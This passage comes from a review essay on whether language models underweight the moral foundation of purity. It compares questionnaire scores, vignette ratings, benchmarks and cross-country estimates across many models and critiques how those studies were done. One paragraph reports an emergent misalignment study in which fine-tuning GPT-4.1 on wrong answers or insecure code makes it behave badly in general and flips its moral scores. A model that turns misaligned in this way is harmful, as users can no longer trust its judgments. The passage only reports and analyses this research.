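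A prompt search by Abdulhai and colleagues gives another reason to doubt what DaVinci2's purity score meant. They looked for the short prompt that would raise each foundation most, relative to the others. For purity, the most effective prompt was "You believe that some people are more important than others", which describes a belief in hierarchy, even though the candidates included "You believe in purity" and "You are religious".

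### Purity in eight languages

By 2024 researchers had moved on to testing chat assistants. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and MistralNeMo in eight languages, 100 times in each. For a human comparison, Aksoy randomly selected 100 people for each of six languages from the international survey by Atari and colleagues. The other two languages, Chinese and Farsi, had too few respondents.

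Aksoy plots the human averages but does not give the numbers. The model scores and test statistics in the paper imply averages of about 3.12 for purity, 3.86 for care and 2.98 for equality. The table compares these with the models' averages over the same six languages, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Respondent | Care | Equality | Purity | Care minus purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.86 | 2.98 | 3.12 | 0.74 |
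| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 2.78 | 3.36 | 1.21 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.52 | 2.63 | 3.25 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.92 | 2.38 | 2.84 | 1.08 |
| MistralNeMo | 3.61 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 0.92 |

The two OpenAI models scored slightly above people on purity. Llama 3.1 and MistralNeMo scored 0.3 to 0.4 of a point below people, so only these two underweight purity in absolute terms. In all four models, however, purity scores were further below care scores than they were in people.

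Whether that counts as relative underweighting depends on fairness, which the MFQ-2 splits into equality and proportionality. All four models rated equality lower than people did. If care and equality together stand for the individualizing foundations, their average exceeds purity by 0.30 in people and by 0.31 to 0.37 in the models, which is nearly the same gap. The models put unusual weight on care, and both purity and equality are low relative to it.

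The low equality scores also don't fit a simple liberal profile, since support for equality is associated with left-wing politics. Most of the equality items concern equal incomes or resources, and a respondent can favour kindness to people who are suffering without wanting everyone to earn the same.

Aksoy's instructions may have raised some scores by encouraging the models to agree. To prevent refusals, Aksoy banned words such as "cannot", "unable" and "however", and told the models not to write negative sentences about the subject of the prompt.

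Aksoy also divided the languages into a WEIRD group (English, French, Spanish and Russian) and a non-WEIRD group (Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese). Three models scored lower on purity in the non-WEIRD group than in the WEIRD group: GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 3.06 against 3.37, Llama 3.1 averaged 2.60 against 2.79, and MistralNeMo averaged 2.60 against 2.84. GPT-4o mini's scores in the individual languages average higher in the non-WEIRD group, at 3.47 against 3.21. The paper's summary table gives these two averages the other way round, but this seems to be an error, because the negative sign of the test statistic agrees with the individual scores.

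Among people, purity scores rise with cultural distance from the United States, so three of the four models get the direction wrong. This grouping is crude, so comparing the models' scores with the national averages from Atari and colleagues is more informative.

| Language | National average for purity | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 | MistralNeMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Egypt 4.19, Saudi Arabia 3.98 | 3.75 | 2.83 | 2.85 | 1.82 |
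| Russian | Russia 3.25 | 3.23 | 3.92 | 3.29 | 3.15 |
| French | France 3.09 | 3.44 | 3.64 | 2.70 | 3.39 |
| Japanese | Japan 2.63 | 3.57 | 3.19 | 3.03 | 2.94 |

All four models scored lower on purity than both Egyptians and Saudis when tested in Arabic, but higher than Japanese respondents when tested in Japanese. A model can therefore underweight purity in one language and overweight it in another, and averaging across languages hides both errors. GPT-4o mini's Arabic and Japanese scores differ by 0.18, while the Egyptian and Japanese averages differ by 1.56.

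MistralNeMo averaged only 1.82 on purity in Arabic, but this has little to do with purity itself, because the model also scored low on care (2.44) and proportionality (1.86) in that language. It may give low ratings to everything, but more likely it has trouble with the task in Arabic.

### Two studies in which models outscored people

In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) found that four language models, on average, scored higher on purity than both liberals and conservatives. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and Wizard-Vicuna, an open model with few safety restrictions, agreement statements from a 2009 study by Graham and colleagues, and compared the answers with those of that study's liberal and conservative participants. The models' pooled default answers on purity averaged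 1.70 points above the liberals and 0.65 above the conservatives. If models generally lacked concern for purity, they should have scored below at least the conservatives.

The models therefore scored no lower on purity than liberals or conservatives, but they also scored higher than both groups on the other four foundations. They scored 0.73 points higher than conservatives on care and 0.97 points higher on fairness, so the gap between those two foundations and purity was about 0.2 points wider for the models than for conservatives. The gap was about 1.5 points narrower for the models than for liberals, who score low on purity.

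A respondent who tends to agree with any statement will score high on purity and on everything else. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues suspect that something like this affected their results, although they think their prompt could also be responsible. Pooling models can also hide differences between them, since one very agreeable model can raise the average of four.

A smaller problem is that the paper describes a scale from 1 to 6, but its printed prompt asks for answers from 0 to 5. If it compared unconverted model answers with human answers from 1 to 6, the models' scores would be a point too low, and the models would exceed people by more than reported. The gaps between foundations wouldn't change, because every score would shift equally.

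*AI Through the Human Lens* (Kundu and Goswami, 2025) also found that models scored higher than people on purity, which it calls sanctity. Kundu and Goswami wrote 360 new questions covering the usual five foundations and liberty, and gave them to DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. A group of 52 people answered 60 of the questions, ten for each foundation. On the ten purity questions, the people averaged 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for DeepSeek V3, 3.3 for Llama and 3.6 for Mixtral.

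Relative underweighting is negligible here too. The people's average for care and fairness was also 2.6, so their gap was zero, and the three models' gaps were all within 0.3 of zero.

However, this human group is an odd baseline. Its highest average was for authority, at 3.3, and its lowest were for fairness and liberty, at 2.3 each. In the American and Norwegian data on the MFQ-30, fairness scores highest. Either these 52 people were unusual or the new questions measure something different from the old ones. Since the MFQ-30 has had years of testing and the new questions haven't, the results are more useful for comparing these models with each other than with people in general.

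### Fifteen assistants on the same questionnaire

The broadest set of default scores comes from *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025), a study of how far personas shift a model's moral answers. As a baseline, Costa, Alves and Vicente gave the MFQ-30 to 15 models from six developers without a persona, asking each question separately, ten times. The models had to begin with a number from 0 to 5 and then explain it.

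Costa and colleagues had no human comparison group, so the last two rows of the table show figures given earlier for the average politically moderate American and for Andersen and Dichas's Norwegian sample, both converted to the 0 to 5 scale.

| Respondent | Average of care and fairness | Purity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 4.42 | 0.83 | 3.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.40 | 0.98 | 3.42 |
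| Grok 4 | 4.15 | 1.27 | 2.88 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.66 | 1.35 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.61 | 1.37 | 3.24 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 4.45 | 1.37 | 3.08 |
| GPT-4o | 4.35 | 1.83 | 2.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.66 | 1.97 | 2.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.67 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.20 | 2.07 | 2.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.48 | 2.28 | 2.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.65 | 2.55 | 2.10 |
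| GPT-4o Mini | 4.87 | 3.32 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3.90 | 3.52 | 0.38 |
| **Average of the 15 models** | 4.26 | 1.95 | 2.31 |
| **Moderate Americans** | 3.39 | 2.10 | 1.29 |
| **Norwegian sample** | 3.48 | 2.33 | 1.14 |

Purity was the lowest of the five foundations in 11 of the 15 models. Thirteen had a wider gap than moderate Americans, so most models in this set underweighted purity in relative terms. Fewer underweighted it in absolute terms. Ten models scored below the moderate American average on purity, four of them by less than 0.3 of a point. The other six, from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite down to Grok 4 Fast in the table, were more than 0.7 below it.

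The gap between care and fairness scores and purity scores is 1.02 points wider for the average model than for moderate Americans. Higher care and fairness scores account for 0.87 points of that difference, and lower purity for only 0.15. Compared with Norwegians, lower purity accounts for about a third of the difference. The average model also scores close to moderate Americans on loyalty (2.53 against 2.67) and authority (2.55 against 2.75). Because it has roughly a moderate's scores on the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) but much higher care and fairness scores, its profile isn't that of an American liberal.

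The average over 15 models can mislead, though, because the models differ most on purity. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is excluded, purity scores span 2.7 points, while fairness scores span only 1.1 and no other foundation's scores span more than 2.3. DeepSeek's purity score fell from 2.55 to 1.35 between V3 and V3.1. Purity scores don't consistently rise or fall with model size. Among OpenAI's models, the smallest versions scored highest, but Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored well below its larger counterpart.

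Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored exactly 2.00 on care, loyalty and authority, with no variation, and it is the only model in the set that rated purity above care. An assistant that usually gives gentle advice is unlikely to treat care as minor. Refusals may explain these scores, since Costa and colleagues had to repeat questions when a reply contained no rating, and a profile based on a few answers obtained this way would look much like this one.

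### GPT-4.1 on the newer questionnaire

A low purity score on the MFQ-30 might come from its questions about God and disgust, which the MFQ-2 dropped. GPT-4.1's MFQ-2 results can help check this. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, a study of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They tested the models as OpenAI had released them, before any such training. They call these "base" models, but all three are finished assistants.

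The scores run from −0.5 to +0.5, and a negative score means that the model endorses the foundation. GPT-4.1's care score of −0.50 is therefore the strongest possible endorsement. If the researchers rescaled the answers linearly, a score of x corresponds to 3 − 4x on the usual scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1's purity score of +0.23 then becomes about 2.1, while Mini's becomes 2.6 and Nano's becomes 3.2.

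The three models rank in the same order as on the MFQ-30, where they scored 0.98, 1.37 and 3.52. GPT-4.1's 2.1 is lower than Ireland's 2.51, the lowest national average. Its care score converts to 5.0, so purity is 2.9 points below care, compared with 1.5 in Ireland. Averaging care with equality, which GPT-4.1 rated as low as purity, still leaves a gap of about 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 for the people in Aksoy's comparison. GPT-4.1 is the clearest case of underweighting in both senses, and the pattern appears on both questionnaires.

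GPT-4.1 averaged 1.42 for loyalty on the MFQ-30, well below the midpoint of 2.5, but about 3.4 on the MFQ-2, above the midpoint of 3. Its low purity score is therefore not just part of a general tendency to score low on the binding foundations.

Vaugrante and colleagues also gave the models definitions of purity and degradation and asked which described them better. GPT-4.1 averaged −0.42, close to the purity end. This is weak evidence of a concern with purity, because hardly anyone would choose "degradation" to describe themselves. Still, the contrast suggests that GPT-4.1's low purity score on the MFQ-2 reflects the questionnaire's particular statements, half of which concern sex, more than a rejection of purity as an ideal.

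High scores after extra training can be misleading. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, its purity score rose to about 3.9, but its care score fell from 5.0 to 2.0, and all six foundations switched to the other side of the midpoint. A model that had simply learned to give wrong answers would produce the same pattern. Training on insecure code raised the purity score to about 4.2, and scores for the other five foundations were also high.

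### Why the studies disagree

These studies conflict partly because they tested different models. GPT-4o mini has one of the highest purity scores in the set of 15. It is also one of the two models that scored higher than people in Aksoy's study and one of the four that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues pooled. DeepSeek V3 scored above the human group in Kundu and Goswami's study, and also above moderate Americans on the MFQ-30. Testing only GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 would have produced a much stronger case that models underweight purity.

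The comparison group matters about as much. The 15 models' average purity score of 1.95 is slightly low compared with moderate Americans and lower still compared with conservatives. Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, at about 1.3, give purity less weight than moderate Americans do, but perhaps not less than liberals do.

Most of the models here date from 2025 or earlier, and results for newer ones, such as Gemma 4 in the Norwegian study, are more limited. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the newer Qwen3.5-9B, but only with persona prompts, so the scores reflect invented people rather than the model's default profile.

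The table sets out the results. For the MFQ-2, relative underweighting depends on whether care alone or care together with equality is the standard.

| Study | Models | Human yardstick | Purity, models against people | Absolute underweighting | Relative underweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues, MFQ-30 | Four GPT-3 engines, PaLM | American, South Korean and anonymous samples | Charts only | Unclear | Unclear |
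| Aksoy, MFQ-2 | GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 600 people, six languages | 3.36 and 3.25 against 3.12 | No | Against care only |
| Aksoy, MFQ-2 | Llama 3.1, MistralNeMo | The same 600 people | 2.84 and 2.69 against 3.12 | Yes | Against care only |
| Smith-Vaniz and colleagues, 2009 items | Four models, pooled | Liberals | 1.70 higher | No | No |
| Smith-Vaniz and colleagues, 2009 items | Four models, pooled | Conservatives | 0.65 higher | No | Slight |
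| Kundu and Goswami, new items | DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Mixtral | 52 people | 3.1 to 3.6 against 2.6 | No | No |
| Costa and colleagues, MFQ-30 | 15 models | Moderate Americans (from another source) | Average 1.95 against 2.10 | 10 of 15, four of them narrowly | 13 of 15 |
| Vaugrante and colleagues, MFQ-2 | GPT-4.1 | Ireland, the lowest of 19 nations (from another source) | About 2.1 against 2.51 | Yes | Yes |
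| Andersen and Dichas, Norwegian MFQ-30 | Gemma 4 | 1,282 Norwegians | Close to the human average | No | Yes |
| Andersen and Dichas, Norwegian MFQ-30 | Qwen3-14B | 1,282 Norwegians | 26.7 against 20.0, on a scale from 6 to 36 | No | No |

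## How models judge concrete purity violations

Endorsing a moral principle and judging an act are different tasks. People answering the MFQ-30 must imagine which "disgusting" or "unnatural" acts an item refers to, but a vignette describes the act, so all respondents judge the same one.

How much people's moral judgments seem to differ can depend on the task. Blumenau and Lauderdale showed British and American respondents pairs of acts, each violating one foundation, and asked which was worse. People from opposite political extremes ranked the acts similarly, but agreed much less when they compared pairs of principles from the questionnaire. Models may likewise differ less from people in judging particular acts than their questionnaire scores suggest.

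### Severity ratings from 21 models

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI to rate the 116 Moral Foundations Vignettes that depict a violation of a moral foundation. The models rated each act in a separate request, from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Kirgis then subtracted from each rating the average that Americans gave the same act when the vignettes first appeared in 2015.

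On average, the models rated violations of purity, loyalty and authority less severely than people did, and violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely. The largest gap was for loyalty, where OpenAI's models were especially lenient. Taken at face value, the averages show that the models underweight purity, both in absolute terms and relative to care, fairness and liberty. But the models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did, so the results don't show indifference to purity. Most of the models also rated merely odd acts, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, at about zero, so they weren't condemning everything they read.

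Part of the method makes some models look more lenient than they are. For OpenAI's five non-reasoning models and xAI's two, Kirgis worked from token probabilities instead of written answers. The score uses only the three most likely answers, where s is the rating and p its probability:

E = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 to a rating of 3, 0.30 to a rating of 2 and 0.05 to a rating of 4. The formula gives 1.80 + 0.60 + 0.20 = 2.60. But these probabilities add up to only 0.95, and dividing by that total gives 2.74. Without the division, the missing 5% counts as if the model had answered "not at all wrong".

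The size of the error depends on how undecided the model is. If the top three answers cover 99% of the probability, the score falls by at most 0.04. The score falls further when a model spreads its probability over all five answers, which may happen most often on acts that people disagree about, including many purity violations. The error can't explain the high ratings for care and fairness, since it lowers every score. It is also unlikely to have produced the whole purity gap, because Kirgis averaged ten written answers for each of the other 14 models.

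The human baseline comes from a politically balanced online panel of adults aged 18 to 40, though Kirgis calls it nationally representative. Only about 30 people rated each scene. Older Americans might have judged the purity violations more harshly, and opinion may have shifted in the decade between the survey and Kirgis's tests of the models. A gap of a few tenths of a point could easily change with another sample.

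The design can't identify causes either. Models from the same provider tended to resemble one another, which would fit an effect of post-training, but Kirgis compared only finished models and could not separate the effects of post-training from those of the text the models had learned from.

### A second set of ratings

Kirgis presents the differences in a chart. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (2026), by Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, is a better source for actual purity averages. They entered 90 of the vignettes into six public chatbots, five times each. They had no human group but used the same scale from 0 to 4, so the 2015 human averages of 2.81 for purity, 2.79 for care and 2.80 for fairness offer a rough comparison.

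DeepSeek V3 averaged 2.92 for purity, slightly above people. Mistral's chatbot averaged 2.74, Grok 3 averaged 2.58 and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 2.36. The 90 scenes may have been a little milder or harsher than the full set, and only Gemini's average, 0.45 below people's, looks clearly too low for that difference to explain.

The models rank differently when purity is scored relative to the other moral foundations. DeepSeek V3's purity score was high, but about 0.2 points below its averages for care (3.13) and fairness (3.15). Gemini's purity average was slightly above its care average of 2.31, so it seems to have been lenient in general, not especially towards purity.

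All six chatbots judged violations of the individualizing foundations more severely than violations of the binding foundations, by 0.53 to 0.93 points. People showed a gap of about 0.4 in the same direction, so the chatbots' gap is not by itself strong evidence of a bias against purity. The human gap comes entirely from loyalty and authority, since people rated purity violations as severely as harm and cheating. Loyalty also stands out in the chatbots' ratings, at 1.50 compared with 1.99 for people. Models' apparent neglect of the binding foundations may therefore reflect loyalty more than purity.

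The chatbots' purity ratings were fairly stable. Oliver and colleagues measured this with an intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when repeated runs rate the same scenes alike. For purity, it was 0.60 for Gemini and between 0.81 and 0.90 for the other five chatbots. High values are easier to get because purity scenes vary widely in severity, but the result suggests that these models weren't rating at random.

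### Do more capable models move further from people?

Kirgis also found that larger and more capable models from a given provider generally lay further from the human baseline. This finding comes from a map made with principal component analysis, which reduces each model's many ratings to two coordinates while preserving as much of the variation between models as possible. Models with similar patterns of ratings appear close together. The newer and more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lay far from the human baseline. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI lay closer, as did smaller and earlier models from all providers.

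The map doesn't establish that models give less weight to purity as they become more capable. Its horizontal axis mainly reflects loyalty, while its vertical axis reflects a trade-off between purity on one side and fairness and liberty on the other. Kirgis describes the capable models as giving less weight to "foundations like loyalty and authority" and more to care, fairness and liberty. A model could move far in that direction with little change in its purity ratings.

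The number of models is also small, with two each from xAI and DeepSeek, and none is newer than 2025. The more capable models were often the newer ones, so the effects of size, release date and changes in training are hard to separate. The appendix describes the data behind the map as 16 sets of responses to 100 questions, which doesn't match 21 models and 116 vignettes. Costa and colleagues found no consistent link between purity scores and model size in their questionnaire results.

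### Choosing the worse of two acts

Ratings may not show a model's moral priorities, because it can rate every violation "very wrong". Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, therefore made models choose which of two vignettes described the morally worse act. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without step-by-step reasoning. They split care into physical and emotional harm, which gave seven kinds of violation and 21 possible pairs. Each model judged all 21 pairs at six levels of severity and in both presentation orders, for a total of 12 sets of choices.

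When Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 sets, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked purity violations second-worst of the seven, and DeepSeek and Grok ranked them third-worst. All four put physical harm first, purity above fairness, and loyalty last. Llama's averages didn't form a consistent ranking. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok are newer than any model that Kirgis tested, and the averages give no sign that these three or Gemini treat purity as a minor concern.

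The individual sets are much less orderly. Wasson and colleagues tested whether the choices were transitive. If a model judges a purity violation worse than cheating, and cheating worse than disloyalty, it should also judge the purity violation worse than disloyalty. The model's majority choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. It followed one ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only eight sets.

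Purity had the least stable position, appearing at both the top and the bottom of the rankings. In one set, Grok ranked purity second-worst, but purity fell to last when the researchers swapped the order of the two acts in each pair. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistent choices, in 26 of 30 comparisons. An average can therefore make purity's position look high and stable when few of the individual sets support that.

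The vignettes also weren't equally severe. Human ratings within a set differed by up to about one point, so a model might judge a purity violation worse than an unfair act only because the researchers had paired a grave purity violation with a milder case of unfairness. Ranking purity above fairness is therefore weak evidence that a model gives purity more weight, though it is evidence against the idea that models routinely dismiss purity violations when unfairness competes with them.

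### Do questionnaire answers predict the verdicts?

If questionnaire scores predicted severity ratings, the many MFQ-30 results would show how models judge purity violations. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues tested for this link by giving GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both the MFQ-30 and 68 vignettes in the same conversation. With each model, they ran 100 conversations with the questionnaire first and 100 with the vignettes first. After removing unusable answers, they had 189 conversations with GPT-4 and 158 with Claude.

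The five questionnaire scores predicted severity ratings for each kind of violation less well for models than for humans. In the original human data, the scores explained between 17% and 38% of the variation in ratings, and each foundation's score helped predict ratings of its own violations. For the models, the scores explained at most about 10%, and usually much less.

The table shows how strongly the purity score predicted each kind of rating, with the other four scores held constant. A coefficient of zero means no relationship. If the purity score measured something specific to purity, the largest coefficient should be in the first row.

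| Kind of violation | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Loyalty | 0.42 | −0.13 |
| Liberty | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Emotional harm | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Authority | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Fairness | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Physical harm | 0.17 | 0.03 |

All of Claude's coefficients were statistically significant, and none of GPT-4's were. In conversations where Claude scored higher on purity, it judged every kind of violation more severely, and the link was stronger for disloyalty than for purity. Its purity score therefore behaved more like a measure of general strictness than of concern about purity. GPT-4's purity score did not help predict its purity ratings.

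Nunes and colleagues call this mismatch hypocrisy, meaning a conflict between the values a model endorses and its judgements of cases. Their result does not fully support that label. Differences in people's scores largely reflect lasting differences between individuals, but all the GPT-4 conversations came from one model, so much of their variation came from the random choice of words and the shuffled order of the items. A model with perfectly stable views on purity would show almost no variation between conversations, so its questionnaire score would not predict its verdicts, even if its principles and verdicts agreed completely.

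A better test would compare many models to see whether those with high purity scores also judge purity violations more harshly. Jung and colleagues made that kind of comparison using advice instead of vignettes, and found little relationship. The two measures do agree for DeepSeek V3, which scored above the human comparison groups on both the MFQ-30 and the purity vignettes. But a single case can't show a general relationship, so a low purity score on the questionnaire remains a poor basis for predicting how a model will judge a particular act.

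The two instruments also cover different parts of purity, so a model could condemn the man with the frozen chicken and still deny that chastity is a virtue.

### Recognizing a violation and giving it weight

Some benchmarks report that models perform worst on purity. This does not show that models underweight purity, because a model can recognize a violation and still give it little weight. For example, it might correctly classify eating the family's dead dog as a purity violation, then rate the act "not too wrong" because nobody suffered. Another model might rate the same act extremely wrong only because the meat could carry disease, in which case the rating would not reflect a concern for purity.

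In *MM-MoralBench*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues mainly tested whether models recognize violations. They used GPT-4o to write ten variations on each of the 116 vignettes, then turned the resulting 1,160 scenes into computer-generated pictures with the main character's words in a speech bubble. Models that can process images had to say whether the behaviour was wrong, name the foundation it violated, and choose between an acceptable and an unacceptable line for the character. The table shows the percentage of correct answers across all three tasks for four of the strongest models, beside the score expected from guessing.

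| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.7 | 90.8 | 69.7 | 72.4 | 63.6 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 82.4 | 89.8 | 66.6 | 62.8 | 58.7 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 85.1 | 69.0 | 65.6 | 61.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 81.6 | 85.6 | 62.8 | 62.9 | 52.8 | 63.0 |
| Guessing | 38.1 | 38.1 | 38.1 | 38.1 | 38.1 | 38.1 |

All four models scored lowest on purity. Yan and colleagues contrast this with the 2015 ratings, in which people judged purity violations the most severe, and conclude that models are fundamentally misaligned with people on purity. But the human ratings measure severity, while the model scores measure agreement with an answer key. No human group took the same test, so nobody knows whether people would also score lowest on purity.

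The 2015 data give some reason to expect that they would. 88.8% of responses rated the purity violations as wrong to some degree, compared with 96.5% for fairness. If all the other responses were "not at all wrong", the average rating among people who condemned the acts was about 3.2 for the purity violations and about 2.9 for the unfair acts. People disagreed more about whether the purity violations were wrong, but those who condemned them did so more harshly. A test that offers only "wrong" and "not wrong" as answers would measure the disagreement but not the severity.

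The answer key creates further difficulties. It is based on the foundation the original vignette was meant to violate and on the lines GPT-4o wrote as acceptable or unacceptable. A model that attributes a purity violation to harm loses a point, even if it judges the act extremely wrong. Some human respondents also chose harm, for example when judging the student with the stranger's toothbrush.

Pictures with speech bubbles may also suit some foundations better than others. A character can insult someone in dialogue, but many purity violations are bodily acts, which dialogue conveys less directly. Yan and colleagues report that models often called violations of the binding foundations acceptable, which is closer to evidence that models give these foundations little weight. But the purity figures in the table combine all three tasks, so they can't show how much of the weakness came from lenient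 verdicts and how much from naming a different foundation.

Capability also has a different effect on this benchmark than in Kirgis's study. Accuracy on purity rose from 58.7% with GPT-4o to 63.6% with GPT-5, and from 50.6% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 61.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models can become better at identifying purity violations while their severity ratings move further from people's, because understanding why an act offends people doesn't require condemning it.

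Oliver and colleagues asked the chatbots to justify each rating in one sentence, which might have shown whether purity itself motivated the ratings. They then used software to sort the justifications by foundation. By one measure, only 22% to 40% of the explanations for purity violations, depending on the chatbot, fell under purity, but elsewhere the paper reports 93%. The higher figure is hard to trust because the researchers used the vignettes' intended foundations to decide which of the software's early labels to keep. The lower figures may be partly due to a word list that missed ordinary ways of expressing disgust.

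Jiao, Murali and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Ethics Benchmark*, also found the lowest scores for purity, but they used the MFQ-30 and measured how far models' answers lay from human averages. For each foundation, the score is

A = 100 × (1 − average of |model's answer − human average| / 5)

The vertical bars remove the sign of the difference. If people average 2.1 on a purity question, a model that answers 1.1 and a model that answers 3.1 both score 80, even though the first gives purity less weight than people do and the second gives it more.

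The human baseline was also lowest for purity, at 86.1 out of 100, compared with 95.2 for care. Jiao and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the baseline, but it presumably reflects how far individual people differ from the average. If so, a model's score for each foundation should be compared with the human baseline for that foundation, not with the model's own score for care. The table shows how many points each model scored below that baseline, with negative numbers for models that scored above it.

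| Model | Care | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.5 | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.6 |

Purity no longer stands out across the models. GPT-4o fell equally far below the baseline on authority and purity, and Claude fell further below it on authority than on purity. Llama and DeepSeek had their largest shortfalls on purity, but these shortfalls don't show whether the models' answers were too low or too high. DeepSeek V3 scored above moderate Americans on purity in Costa and colleagues' data, so its poor result here may come partly from giving purity more weight than people do.

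## What models know about other people's purity values

Nearly all the scores and ratings described so far are defaults. A researcher can also ask how the average Egyptian would answer, or tell the model to answer as a devout Egyptian, and these answers may differ from the default. An atheist who has studied Islam may feel no need to wash before prayer but can still explain why believers do. Similarly, a model that gives chastity a low rating by default could still estimate accurately how much Egyptians value it.

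If models with low default purity scores can accurately estimate how much other people value purity, developers might close much of the gap by telling a model whom it is advising. If those estimates are also too low, the model would still underestimate how much purity matters to that person.

### Estimates for 48 countries

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models estimate the moral values of people in different countries. Some academics have proposed using models in place of survey participants, which would require these estimates to be accurate. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes the method. The human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries, who rated statements covering the six foundations of the MFQ-2 from 1 to 5. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's population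 by age and sex. They then asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would answer, repeating every question ten times and collecting 103,680 answers. They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

The models underestimated purity and equality in most countries, particularly in less Westernized regions, and tended to overestimate care and authority in Western ones. The abstract lists care as the main overestimate and purity as the main underestimate but gives no figure for either. The models also overestimated overall moral concern in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

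One cause may be that the models' estimates vary too little between countries. In a university profile of her work (Sales, 2025), Zewail describes a "cultural blindness" in models, which treat moral values as if everyone endorsed them equally. Uniform estimates would be especially inaccurate for purity, which has the strongest link to cultural distance of the six foundations. Compared with the national averages from Atari and colleagues, an estimate of 3.0 for every country would be 1.19 points too low for Egypt and 0.80 too low for Nigeria, but 0.49 too high for Ireland. Uniformity alone would therefore produce errors in both directions, but the models underestimated purity in most countries, so their estimates must also be too low in general.

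Zewail and colleagues measured the overall error for each country with the Euclidean distance between the estimated and actual scores:

D = √[ Σ (m_f − h_f)² ]

Here m_f is the model's estimate for a foundation, h_f is the human average, and the sum runs over all six foundations. The distance was largest for countries in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. Because the errors are squared, the distance doesn't show whether an estimate was too high or too low. A large distance also doesn't necessarily mean that purity was the problem. An estimate that is one point too low on purity and exact on everything else has a distance of 1, and so does one that misses every foundation by about 0.41.

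The errors partly resemble the models' default profiles. In Aksoy's study, the default scores of two OpenAI models were also higher than people's on care and lower on equality. The models' estimates for other people may therefore lean towards their own defaults, or the same training may have shaped both. The resemblance is weaker for purity, which neither model underweighted in absolute terms.

Asking in English might have biased the results against non-Western countries. To test this, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations.

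A further test used morality-as-cooperation, a theory that divides morality into seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping family, returning favours and being brave. The test used data from 63 countries in 29 languages, and the estimates were again badly wrong for non-Western populations. The general problem is therefore unlikely to be specific to moral foundations theory. The test provides little evidence about purity, though, because purity is not one of the theory's seven kinds of cooperation.

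Some of the models' error may come from how people use rating scales. In the survey by Atari and colleagues, Egyptians gave high ratings to care as well as purity, and a model that failed to predict a national habit of choosing high numbers would underestimate every foundation. The purity items were also less comparable across countries than those of any other foundation. However, participants answered online and may be more educated and globally connected than their compatriots. If such people care less about purity, as the Brazilian and American class differences in the early story studies suggest, the models underestimate purity by more than the measured amount.

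The OpenAI models that Dolan names date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

### Family values in 32 countries

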